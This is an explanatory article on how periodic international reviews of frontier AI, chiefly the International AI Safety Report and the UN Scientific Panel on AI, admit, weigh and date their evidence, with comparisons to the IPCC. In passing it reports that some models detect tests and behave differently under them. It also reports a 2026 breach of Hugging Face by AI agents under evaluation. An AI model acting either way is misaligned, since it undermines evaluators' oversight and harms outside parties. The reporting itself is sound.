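# Periodic International Reviews of Frontier AI and How They Admit Their Sources

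## What the reviews are and who produces them

Periodic international reviews of frontier AI assess what the most capable general-purpose AI systems can do and what risks they bring. Experts write each review for many governments. The two main ones are the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned after a summit in 2023, and the reports of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body that the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025. Both synthesize research, test results and company documents that other people have produced. Their conclusions therefore depend heavily on which sources the writers admit and how far they trust them.

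Governments want such a synthesis because they have to make decisions about AI before the evidence is complete. Both bodies call this the "evidence dilemma". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Most countries, including many advanced economies, also lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models themselves, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). That report cites estimates that the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that much of the most current information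 belongs to companies that guard it closely. A government without its own testing institute has to rely mostly on what developers choose to publish and how third parties interpret it.

### The International AI Safety Report

The series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks. As host, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead the work. His team presented an interim edition at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, in time for the Paris summit that February, according to the UK government's publication page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The second came out shortly before a summit in India, on 3 February 2026 according to the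 press release for the *International AI Safety Report* (2026).

More than 30 people write the text, with Bengio as Chair. Countries and international organisations nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives only technical feedback on drafts. Senior academics, companies and civil society groups also comment on drafts. Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) provides the secretariat, and the British government has promised to keep providing it until the participating countries agree on a permanent home.

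That arrangement gives one country an unusually large role in an international document. Pouget and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the UK government had set the procedures on its own and given the Chair full editorial control. When it published the first full edition, the government said that the Chair and the advisory panel had agreed the principles and procedures, and that no government or company had influenced the content. By both accounts, Bengio and his writers have editorial control, and governments have no vote on the text.

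### The UN Panel

An advisory body to the Secretary-General proposed a UN panel, and member states took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, sets out the details. It calls for a panel of 40 members, serving in a personal capacity for three years, to issue one summary report a year and thematic briefs when they see the need. The panel's work is limited to non-military AI.

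The Secretary-General recommended 40 people selected through an open call, and the Assembly appointed them for terms that began on 12 February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees may not serve, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

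The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office, and presented it on 6 and 7 July in Geneva at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum open to all 193 member states. The United Nations (2026) described the report as initial work ahead of a first comprehensive report, which will go to the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. On 21 September 2026 the Panel issued its first thematic brief, an assessment of that summer's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The United Nations release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) labelled the brief an "advance unedited version".

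The resolution requires Panel members to speak for themselves and declare their interests. This is a narrower form of independence than the UN described in its July press release, which called members independent of any government, company or institution. Members have employers, some of which build frontier AI. Joëlle Barral, for example, is an executive at Google DeepMind, as The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* noted in September 2026.

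The two reviews also share people. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, senior advisers on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, are members of the UN Panel, and so is Balaraman Ravindran, whom India had nominated to the Report's advisory panel. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarised a July expert meeting and recorded a sense that views on AI risk were converging, partly because the two reports list similar issues. Some of that agreement comes from the same experts contributing to both reports, so it should count for less than agreement between two separate groups.

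| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Bletchley Park summit, November 2023; commission from the UK government | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
| Who appoints | The UK government chose the Chair; countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate the advisory panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who writes | A team of over 30 under the Chair, lead writers and chapter leads | The 40 members, who may form working groups and consult outside experts |
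| Who has the last word | The Chair, who bears ultimate responsibility | The members together, by "broad consensus"; no member need endorse every point |
| Subject matter | General-purpose AI; since 2026, mainly risks arising at the frontier | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain |
| Recommendations | None on specific policies | Report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |

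Neither body may tell governments what to do. The Panel's co-chairs defended that limit in Geneva, arguing that recommendations would politicise the Panel's evidence. But the Panel's preliminary report states that concrete steps to close the gaps exist and require sustained investment by member states, which a finance ministry could fairly read as advice.

The usual model for international scientific assessment is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Appointed scientists assess the published research on climate change in cycles of five to seven years, and representatives of the IPCC's 195 member governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

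Pouget and colleagues had recommended that the UN build something close to this for AI, with governments as co-authors, and leave the fast technical review to a separate body of scientists. They warned that a purely scientist-led process under the UN might lack both sharp content on risk and the political legitimacy that comes from government involvement. The General Assembly nonetheless chose scientists serving in a personal capacity and kept only the right to hear from the co-chairs, up to twice a year, and respond. This made it possible to produce a report in five months, but it also means that no government has endorsed any of it.

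### How the United States and China take part

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, so the conduct of these two governments matters most.

The UK government's membership list of 4 July 2025 for the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* includes nominees from both the United States and China. They are Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The list covers 30 countries plus the EU, the OECD and the UN. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists the same three organisations and 29 countries, with only the United States missing. Bengio confirmed at the time of publication that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version, but the reason is not public.

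After the withdrawal, the Report lacked one government's backing but had lost very little expertise. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were still among its writers, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed drafts. Nominating someone had never meant that a government endorsed the Report, which carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments supporting it. China kept its nominee, and two Tsinghua University professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, served as senior advisers.

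The American position at the UN hardened in stages. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Panel, without a vote, so the United States did not vote against it. The United States could easily have asked for a vote. At the same meeting, it demanded one on an unrelated text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States and cast the only vote against that text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* summary.

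Six months later, when the Assembly appointed the members, the American delegate did ask for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 of the 193 member states have no recorded vote. The American delegate called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but alleged that the expert Russia had nominated had links to Russian state institutions, and he raised a possible conflict of interest.

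China voted in favour, as Newsday reported, and its delegate urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Tanner and colleagues report that China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization outside the UN, with a provisional seat in Shanghai, and that 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish it.

The Panel has two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two Chinese members, Haitao Song and Jian Wang. Two is the maximum for any nationality. Members serve in a personal capacity, so the Americans' presence does not indicate Washington's view, and the vote did not remove them. Although the US government objects to the Panel as constituted, it sent a White House adviser to speak at the Geneva Dialogue, where the Panel presented its report.

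### Joint tests and the US-China dialogue

Two other international efforts do similar work but are not reviews. One is the network of national AI institutes, which began with ten members. In the part of their mission statement that NIST, the American standards agency, published at the launch, the members describe a forum for building a common technical understanding of AI risks and spreading compatible practices. In their joint tests, several institutes run the same trials on chosen models, largely to find out whether their methods agree. A review might use the results as a source, but the tests do not assess the whole body of evidence.

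The other is a dialogue between the United States and China, which the two governments announced on 25 and 26 September 2026 together with a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' texts.

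In a November speech that the Russian state agency Sputnik quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. After the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said on television that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A review would find it hard to use one side's account of an oral understanding as evidence of more than what Bessent said. No account of the dialogue so far mentions a shared assessment, published or planned.

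### Benchmarks, system cards and time horizons

Three kinds of evidence come up constantly in the reviews.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems with one another or with people. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. A high score shows that a system can do those tasks under those conditions, but how well it will perform in ordinary use is uncertain. The same systems still fail at simple tasks such as counting the objects in a picture, and some models can now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently during tests.

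A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran, the capabilities it found and the safeguards it added. The developer knows the most about those tests but also has a product to sell, and its report is often the only public account of them.

A time horizon expresses an AI system's ability as a length of human working time. Researchers first measure how long skilled people need for each of a range of tasks, from minutes to many hours. They then have the AI system attempt the same tasks and fit a curve to its success rate against the human times. Success usually falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and hardly any that take a day, its 50% horizon is two hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter, perhaps much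 shorter, so a horizon means little without its success rate. The AI system's own working time can differ from the human's, since it may finish a two-hour task in minutes or take all night.

### Admitting a source, weighing it, wording the finding

Turning evidence into a sentence in a review involves three decisions. Admission is the decision that a source may count as evidence at all. Weight is how much an admitted source contributes to a finding. Wording is the sentence the writers finally agree on. People often argue about one of these decisions while believing they are arguing about another.

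A passage from the UN Panel's preliminary report shows the difference between admission and weight. The Panel cited "one study" that found the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. It added that if the rate continues, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. Whether the study could appear in the report, given where it was published and who had checked it, was a question of admission. How much a measurement on software tasks reveals about other kinds of work, and how far the trend can be extended beyond the data, are questions of weight. Bengio made the same distinction in September between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate.

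The Panel used the words "one study", "certain" and "if" to express its judgement. Such words are easily lost. UN News' *'The science is here'*, the UN's own report on the launch, omits the condition and says simply that AI agents will soon complete tasks that take days or weeks.

The effect of an objection therefore depends on the stage at which it is made. If an objector keeps a source out, readers may never learn that it existed. If the objector only gets the source given less weight, it stays in the review with a caveat. A change of wording can weaken a finding without changing the list of references. Under consensus admission, a source or a finding drawn from it enters only if no participant sustains an objection. This gives each participant power at the earliest stage, where its use is hardest to see. Ireland's representative objected more visibly to the interim *International AI Safety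 Report* in 2024, publishing a short dissent that called the general tone "excessively negative". The complaint was about wording, and readers could compare it with the text.

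## Setting the scope, the cut-off date and the interval between reviews

A review's scope is the range of subjects it covers, and its cut-off date is the point after which its writers take in no new evidence. Both are set before the writers judge any particular study. An excellent study is left out if its subject is excluded or if it comes out a week late. Both limits therefore work like rules on sources, but they can be applied without reading the source.

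### Evidence that each scope shuts out

The UN General Assembly confined the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to the non-military domain, so the Panel's preliminary report leaves out military uses of AI and lethal autonomous weapons. For the same reason, the Panel treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain". It still covers misuse by non-state actors, which it lists among the gaps in the evidence. The Panel writes that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the actual extent of the risk is poorly understood.

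The Panel's scope therefore depends on who misuses the technology, but much of the evidence applies to both state and non-state users. For example, a test of whether a model gives useful help with growing a pathogen is relevant to both a terrorist group and an army's weapons laboratory. The Panel can use the result only for what it implies about the terrorists. It would presumably exclude a study of how much the model helps trained scientists in a state weapons programme. The Panel's statement of its mandate contains no rule for mixed cases, such as an armed group with a state sponsor.

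The *International AI Safety Report* has a different limit, which Bengio and colleagues chose themselves. They narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition had also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition still covers labour markets and human autonomy, so "emerging risks" includes much more than weapons and loss of control.

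The 2026 edition gives two reasons for narrowing its scope. The UN Panel could take up the broader concerns, and a careful synthesis helps most where scientific understanding is most limited. The second reason favours subjects on which the evidence is weak. If the 2026 edition seems less certain than its predecessor, the change of subjects may be as much the cause as any change in the science.

The Safety Report also covers only general-purpose AI. Pouget and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this omits recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect societies on a large scale. But the definition is flexible enough that the 2026 edition counts AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, which work on biological molecules, as general-purpose models because people can adapt them to many tasks in biology. A stricter definition would have excluded evidence about biological design tools, which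 is relevant to the report's section on biological weapons.

| Evidence | 2026 Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| A trial of AI-supported breast cancer screening | Outside: a benefit of task-specific AI | Inside |
| Measurements of data centres' water use | Outside, although the 2025 edition covered environmental impacts | Inside |
| A test of whether a chatbot helps novices make a pathogen | Inside | Inside, as evidence on non-state misuse |
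| A study of AI in a state's biological weapons programme | Not excluded by the stated scope | Outside |
| Field data on autonomous weapons | No section deals with them | Outside |

Bengio and colleagues present the two scopes as complementary, which is fair for privacy or the environment because the Panel covers them. However, neither review covers military AI, and judging sources carefully cannot correct that omission.

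Pouget and colleagues explain why no scope suits everybody. Many governments worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its most advanced risks, and a review limited to those risks may not interest them enough for them to act on it. A broad review takes longer and gives participants more to disagree about. Some of the countries most concerned with risk might also object that the other subjects draw attention away from it.

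### The age of the evidence when people read it

Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and their report came out about two months later, on 3 February 2026. If the next edition follows after a year, governments will rely on this one until February 2027, when its newest evidence will be 14 months old.

The UN Panel worked faster. Its members first met in March 2026 and finished the preliminary report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The references include a page dated 28 May, less than five weeks before the release on 1 July. That evidence will be about a year old when the next annual report is due in May 2027.

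Whether a year matters depends on how fast the thing in question changes. Suppose a capability measures C at the cut-off date and doubles every d months. After m months it has grown to C × 2^(m/d), while the report still gives the figure C. The report therefore understates the capability by a factor of 2^(m/d). The Panel's doubling time of four to seven months for software tasks gives these factors:

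| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month (UN report at release, roughly) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 months (Safety Report at release) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 12 months (UN report in May 2027) | 8 | 3.3 |
| 14 months (Safety Report a year after release) | 11.3 | 4 |

The year's wait for the next edition therefore adds far more to the understatement than the two months of production. The same calculation also shows how often a review should appear. The understatement stays within a factor of k if the evidence is never older than d × log₂(k) months, where d is the doubling time in months. With two months of production time and a tolerance of a factor of four, a seven-month doubling time allows an edition every 12 months and a four-month doubling time allows one every six. If governments will tolerate only a factor of two, the intervals shrink to five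 months and two months respectively.

These results depend on the strong assumption that growth continues at a constant rate on the same kinds of task. Over a five-year cycle like the IPCC's, even the seven-month doubling time gives a factor of about 380, but five years is too long to rely on constant growth. The calculation also requires a measure with no upper limit. The Panel notes that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and it cannot double again because the maximum is 100%.

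The calculation also assumes that readers take the printed figure as current. Someone who knows the doubling time can correct for the delay, although the corrected figure is an extrapolation, not a measurement. The delay is counted from the cut-off date, as if every study described the best system available that day. Testing a model and writing up the results takes time, so the evidence is usually older. Finally, an 11-fold increase in task length does not mean 11 times the risk, since a capability can grow without a matching growth in harm.

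The Safety Report's own figures fit the slower rate. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Task length therefore at least tripled in 12 months, a doubling time of at most about seven and a half months.

Measurements from 2026 look much higher, but they are not comparable with the Safety Report's half hour, because they use a 50% success rate and the report's "reliably" implies a rate well above that. They come from METR, a research nonprofit whose work appears in the Panel's references and which estimates models' time horizons. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. In May it added an early version of a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. Comparing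 those 16 hours with the half hour would give a 32-fold increase within about five months of the cut-off date, while the formula predicts a factor of 2.4 at the faster rate.

A better comparison is between METR's two figures, which differ by a factor of at least three. Even these are not fully comparable, because METR corrected its method in March, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, and the figure of 320 minutes predates the correction. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the later figure is only a lower bound. At a doubling time of four months, a tripling takes over six months, but METR published these two figures only about four months apart. Two models cannot establish a trend, since progress comes in jumps as companies release new systems, but they do suggest that the faster column of the table is a realistic case to plan for.

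### Updates, briefs and reviews after an event

Producing an edition every six months would be expensive, so both bodies publish shorter documents between editions. The Safety Report's team issued two Key Updates, in October and November 2025. An update provides newer evidence only on the subjects it covers. These two came roughly nine and ten months after the January 2025 edition and only a few months before the next one, too late for a government that had to make a decision that spring. A single update halfway through the year, with the same two months of production, would reduce the greatest age of the evidence from 14 months to eight. At the faster doubling time, the understatement would fall from a factor of 11.3 to four.

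The UN Panel plans to update its report through the year and to publish thematic briefs on pressing issues. Its July list of possible subjects includes the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and uses of AI in fields such as space, the courts and financial markets. The first brief was mainly about the Hugging Face breach instead, and appeared about ten weeks after the attack.

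That brief was in effect a review triggered by an event. Its great advantage is that the evidence reaches governments while they are still deciding how to respond, whenever the annual report is due. But while a break-in at a well-known company gets noticed within days, the effects of chatbots on children's development build up slowly and may never produce a single event that prompts a brief. If the Panel chose its subjects in response to incidents, it would collect ever more evidence on sudden, public failures and fall behind on the slow ones. The members choose the subjects, so they can correct for this, but they are not required to.

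Pouget and colleagues proposed a division of work in which the UN would take several years over each broad report, while a narrow review of advanced AI would appear every year. The General Assembly instead asked for a broad report every year, so the Panel has taken on a wide range of subjects at the pace they recommended for the narrow review.

The fast pace leaves less time for review. Outside readers comment on the Safety Report in two rounds, and planning alone took from February to July 2025. The UN Panel's account of its three months describes only work among its own members, and it calls the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which means the wider consultation follows publication. There are small signs of haste, such as a chart of benchmark scores with two titles, one ending in April 2026 and the other in May. That slip is harmless, but a wrong figure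 could be missed in the same way.

When a subject changes within months, publishing early and revising later seems reasonable, provided the writers call the result preliminary, as the Panel did, and then revise it. A longer review would catch more mistakes in the evidence, but the evidence would go out of date in the meantime. There is much less reason to hurry with subjects that change slowly, such as the effects of AI on employment.

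### The dispute over the IPCC's timetable

Governments have argued for nearly three years over whether the three main reports of the IPCC's seventh climate assessment must all be ready for the second "global stocktake", which concludes at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. In a stocktake, which the Paris Agreement requires every five years, governments assess their collective progress. The three reports are divided by subject: Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers mitigation, meaning ways to limit climate change.

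Last time, the dates fitted. The sixth assessment was completed in March 2023 and provided direct scientific input to the first stocktake, according to the IPCC. This time the member governments failed at six meetings in a row to agree on a schedule. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four options that were left after the sixth meeting, in Addis Ababa in October 2026:

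| | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| Option 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| Option 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| Option 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Bomzan also gives June 2028 as the end of the stocktake's technical phase, in which experts and officials work through the evidence. Under all four options, only the report on physical science comes out before then. Even if all the reports came out in 2028, as some governments want, those on impacts and mitigation would reach the politicians at the summit but come too late for the technical phase.

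Many developed countries, the small island states and the Least Developed Countries group want all three IPCC reports in 2028 (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted that deadline. In Addis Ababa, eight countries, including Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and Iran, backed 2029 for the reports on impacts and mitigation (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions*).

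An assessment can only draw on research that exists when its authors finish, which is one reason to wait. Governments asking for more time told Reuters for *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that some scientists in poorer countries struggle to publish in time. Others cannot take time off from their jobs for unpaid IPCC work. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, said of a very quick process that "it wouldn't be inclusive". Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* records worries that the schedule leaves too little time to fill gaps in the scientific literature and that reviewing several reports back to back would overburden governments with few staff.

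Those who want a 2028 deadline reply that an assessment is of little use after governments have made their decision. Without the new reports, the latest IPCC assessment available to the stocktake would be one completed more than five and a half years before the summit. The Reuters report says that, without an up-to-date consensus, governments would have to discuss questions such as whether some warming can be reversed.

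An early date keeps the latest research, perhaps much of it from poorer countries, out of the assessment, while a late date means the assessment misses the stocktake. Governments can cause either result by pushing for a particular date, without objecting to any paper. Their motives are hard to judge, because a government that asks for more time in the name of rigour may dislike the likely findings on mitigation or may lack reviewers.

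Both camps appeal to inclusion, so it does not settle the matter. IISD's *IPCC 63 reveals entrenched positions on AR7 workplan* makes the same point about an earlier meeting in Lima. The poorest countries as a group want the reports in 2028, which weakens the claim that a delay is for their benefit. In Addis Ababa, Zambia offered a way to partly meet both concerns. It argued that the IPCC could deliver in time for the stocktake if it avoided overlapping reviews and gave developing countries more support. Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions.

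Member governments must agree on when an IPCC report will appear and on what its summary says. Neither AI review requires governments to agree on its release date. Governments can set the date of a summit or a UN meeting, and the writers then decide what they can finish by that date.

The dispute remains open. IPCC chair Jim Skea had warned that a timetable matching the stocktake depended on a decision by the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). He suspended the October meeting without a decision. Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026) reports that at the COP31 summit in Turkey in November, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia again opposed having the reports ready for 2028, and that Kenya, with China's support, asked for more time and resources for scientists from developing countries.

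The IPCC meeting resumed online on 1 December and ended early on 4 December. Governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until their next meeting in person, in Singapore in March 2027, which Skea thought would be too late for a 2028 schedule. The IPCC announced that work on all planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called this announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading" because the work would go on under very difficult conditions. Carbon Brief journalist Robert McSweeney had also heard that the decision covers work only up to the Singapore meeting, but he had not yet checked the details.

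## Assigning the work of finding, screening and recording sources

Suppose a research institute posts a preprint, a paper that no independent referee has checked, reporting that AI agents can complete programming projects that take people a week. Before a review cites it, someone has to find and propose it, and someone has to judge whether it is good enough. Someone should also record what happened, other people need a chance to object, and someone has to make the final decision. One writer could do nearly all of this in an afternoon, but reviews divide the work so that other people can catch one person's mistake or bias.

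The table follows the preprint through the two AI reviews and through the IPCC.

| Step | Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes the source | A writer, perhaps at the suggestion of an adviser or outside reviewer | A member, in one of seven working groups | A chapter author, perhaps at a reviewer's suggestion |
| Screens it | The writers; no separate screener | The working group; no separate screener | The chapter's authors |
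| Keeps the record | No one named for sources; the secretariat collates advisers' comments | No one named | A technical support unit |
| Can object | Senior advisers, national nominees, outside reviewers | Any of the 40 members | Expert reviewers and governments |
| Decides | The Chair | The members together | The chapter's authors; review editors check how they handled comments |

### Writers, advisers and the secretariat of the Safety Report

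The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the published principles and procedures for the series. They apply to the two versions of the first report and were due to be reviewed before any later report, but the 2026 edition has the same main roles.

The Chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers who give them direction. The writer responsible for AI agents would probably be the one to find the preprint. The rules allow high-quality sources that haven't been peer reviewed, but they don't assign anyone in particular to check the quality. The writer who proposes the preprint therefore also does the first screening, and nobody else has to sign off on it.

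The draft then goes to the nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel, who should meet at least twice for each report. Suppose one nominee comments that the programming projects in the preprint were unrealistically tidy. The secretariat collates her comment with the others and coordinates the edits. The Chair, who also settles disputes, decides whether the preprint stays. But the nominees don't receive the studies that the writers looked at and left out, so they can hardly object to the omission of one they have never heard of.

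The nominees do not write the text, which protects it from government influence, but they comment on drafts to counter the habits of a small circle of researchers who know one another's work. However, the Chair chooses the writers and the senior advisers, and he also chairs the meetings where the nominees criticise the draft. A nominee who thinks the writers have relied on a weak paper therefore has to convince the person who appointed those writers.

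The secretariat has several jobs too. It helps recruit the writers, sets up the advisory panel with the governments concerned, and handles that panel's comments. It is part of the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and publishes results that a review's writers would want to use. If the preprint came from the institute, the institute's own staff would be collating the objections to it. This weakness in the design is not evidence of interference, but readers have little means of ruling it out. The duties that the UK government lists for the secretariat do not include publishing the comments or the replies.

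### Members, UN staff and rapporteurs

Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 that members of the UN Panel had ranked the seven working groups and chosen the one where they could contribute most (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript). The preprint would probably come in through the group on AI science, although the groups on the economy and on security might want it too.

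In each working group, a volunteer facilitator kept the schedule, circulated drafts and brought problems to a weekly meeting of the whole Panel. Facilitators had no extra say over the content. An editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, also met weekly and made urgent decisions about the text. Any member could read every group's drafts and attend every meeting.

That openness is the Panel's main protection against a bad source. An economist, for example, can notice that the computer scientists have read too much into a programming test. But most members had two or three meetings a week, and the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes the position as unpaid, so few of them probably had much time to check another group's references.

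Members also propose, screen and approve one another's work, and sometimes their own. For example, the preliminary report cites a chapter on generative AI and children's rights whose first author is Sonia Livingstone, a British member who studies children's use of digital media. Citing it is reasonable, because she is a leading authority on the subject and the report would be worse without her research. But another member who had no part in the chapter should check it, and Bengio did not mention a rule requiring this in his account of the method.

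The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a secretariat of 21 people, all named at the end of its report. Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, coordinates it. Three of the 21 provide editing and drafting support. They answer to the Panel on substance and language, and to their employer, the United Nations University, on administrative matters. This split is meant to stop UN officials from softening a finding by giving orders to the drafting staff. The drafting staff must still follow the secretariat's timelines and share their work with it, so officials can see the text early even though they have no formal say in it.

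Nine others are rapporteurs, who usually record and summarise discussions. Three come from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and two from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Two come from the UN human rights office, one from the industrial development agency and one from the peacekeeping department. The note on whom the drafting staff answer to does not cover the rapporteurs. Rapporteurs have no vote on the report, but their summaries can influence a draft. UNESCO also published at least one of the report's sources.

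Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments had wanted a narrower role for the UN. He says they wanted UN staff to handle logistics and stay out of the content and working methods. They were also unwilling to put the secretariat in the technology office and preferred to draw on a group of agencies. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for mandates and donor money, and give governments advice that suits the agencies' own interests. This is one negotiator's view, but it explains why the choice of which office takes the notes matters.

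The technology office, the ITU and UNESCO had already helped to choose the members. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres reported that they reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 places. An agency that screens the candidates and later supports the winners could favour people who like its programmes. This is only a possibility, and the Secretary-General's recommendation and the General Assembly's vote were separate steps that could limit it. But outsiders have little information for judging whether it happened. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the American delegate objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel.

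### The IPCC's review editors and support units

The IPCC differs from the AI reviews mainly in how it handles criticism. Each chapter has review editors, who do not write it. They check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment and that the text reflects real controversies.

Each working group also has a technical support unit, a small professional staff that runs the review rounds and keeps the comments and the authors' replies. The unit holds copies of sources that reviewers cannot otherwise get. When the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the comments and replies. Working Group I received more than 78,000 comments on the drafts of its 2021 report.

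A reviewer who thought our preprint's tasks were too tidy would therefore get a written answer, and a review editor would check whether it met the objection. The review editor cannot overrule the authors, but authors who know that a colleague will read their reply, and that the public can read it later, have good reason to answer seriously. Neither AI review's published account of its method includes anyone with this job.

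At the IPCC, a technical support unit works for the co-chairs who lead the report, and the government of a co-chair's country usually pays for it. This resembles Britain's position in the Safety Report, but the IPCC publishes the review comments, which makes it easier to see whether the host government's objections got special treatment.

The IPCC also separates making the rules from applying them. All member governments adopt its procedures, including its policy on conflicts of interest, and elected bureaus administer them. The General Assembly could not agree on detailed principles for the UN Panel and passed what Oweke calls a vague resolution. He concludes that the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must now both write and administer the Panel's rules. If a member complained that a co-chair had pushed a source through, that co-chair would help decide how to handle the complaint.

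Copying the whole IPCC system would make an annual report impossible. Oweke attributes the years that IPCC reports take partly to these layers of governments, elected bodies and experts. Adding only review editors would take much less time. The UN Panel could appoint one from outside its membership for each of its seven working groups, and the editors could read the drafts and objections while the writing continued.

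### Registers, comment logs, archives and declarations

A source register is a shared list of the sources that the writers considered, including the ones they rejected. A useful entry gives the source's version and date, who proposed it and who checked it. It also records whether either person wrote or funded the source or works with its authors, what was decided and why, and which sentences rely on the source. For the preprint, the entry might record that a member of the AI science group proposed the March version, that an economist with no connection to the institute checked it, and that the Panel admitted it as evidence on programming tasks only.

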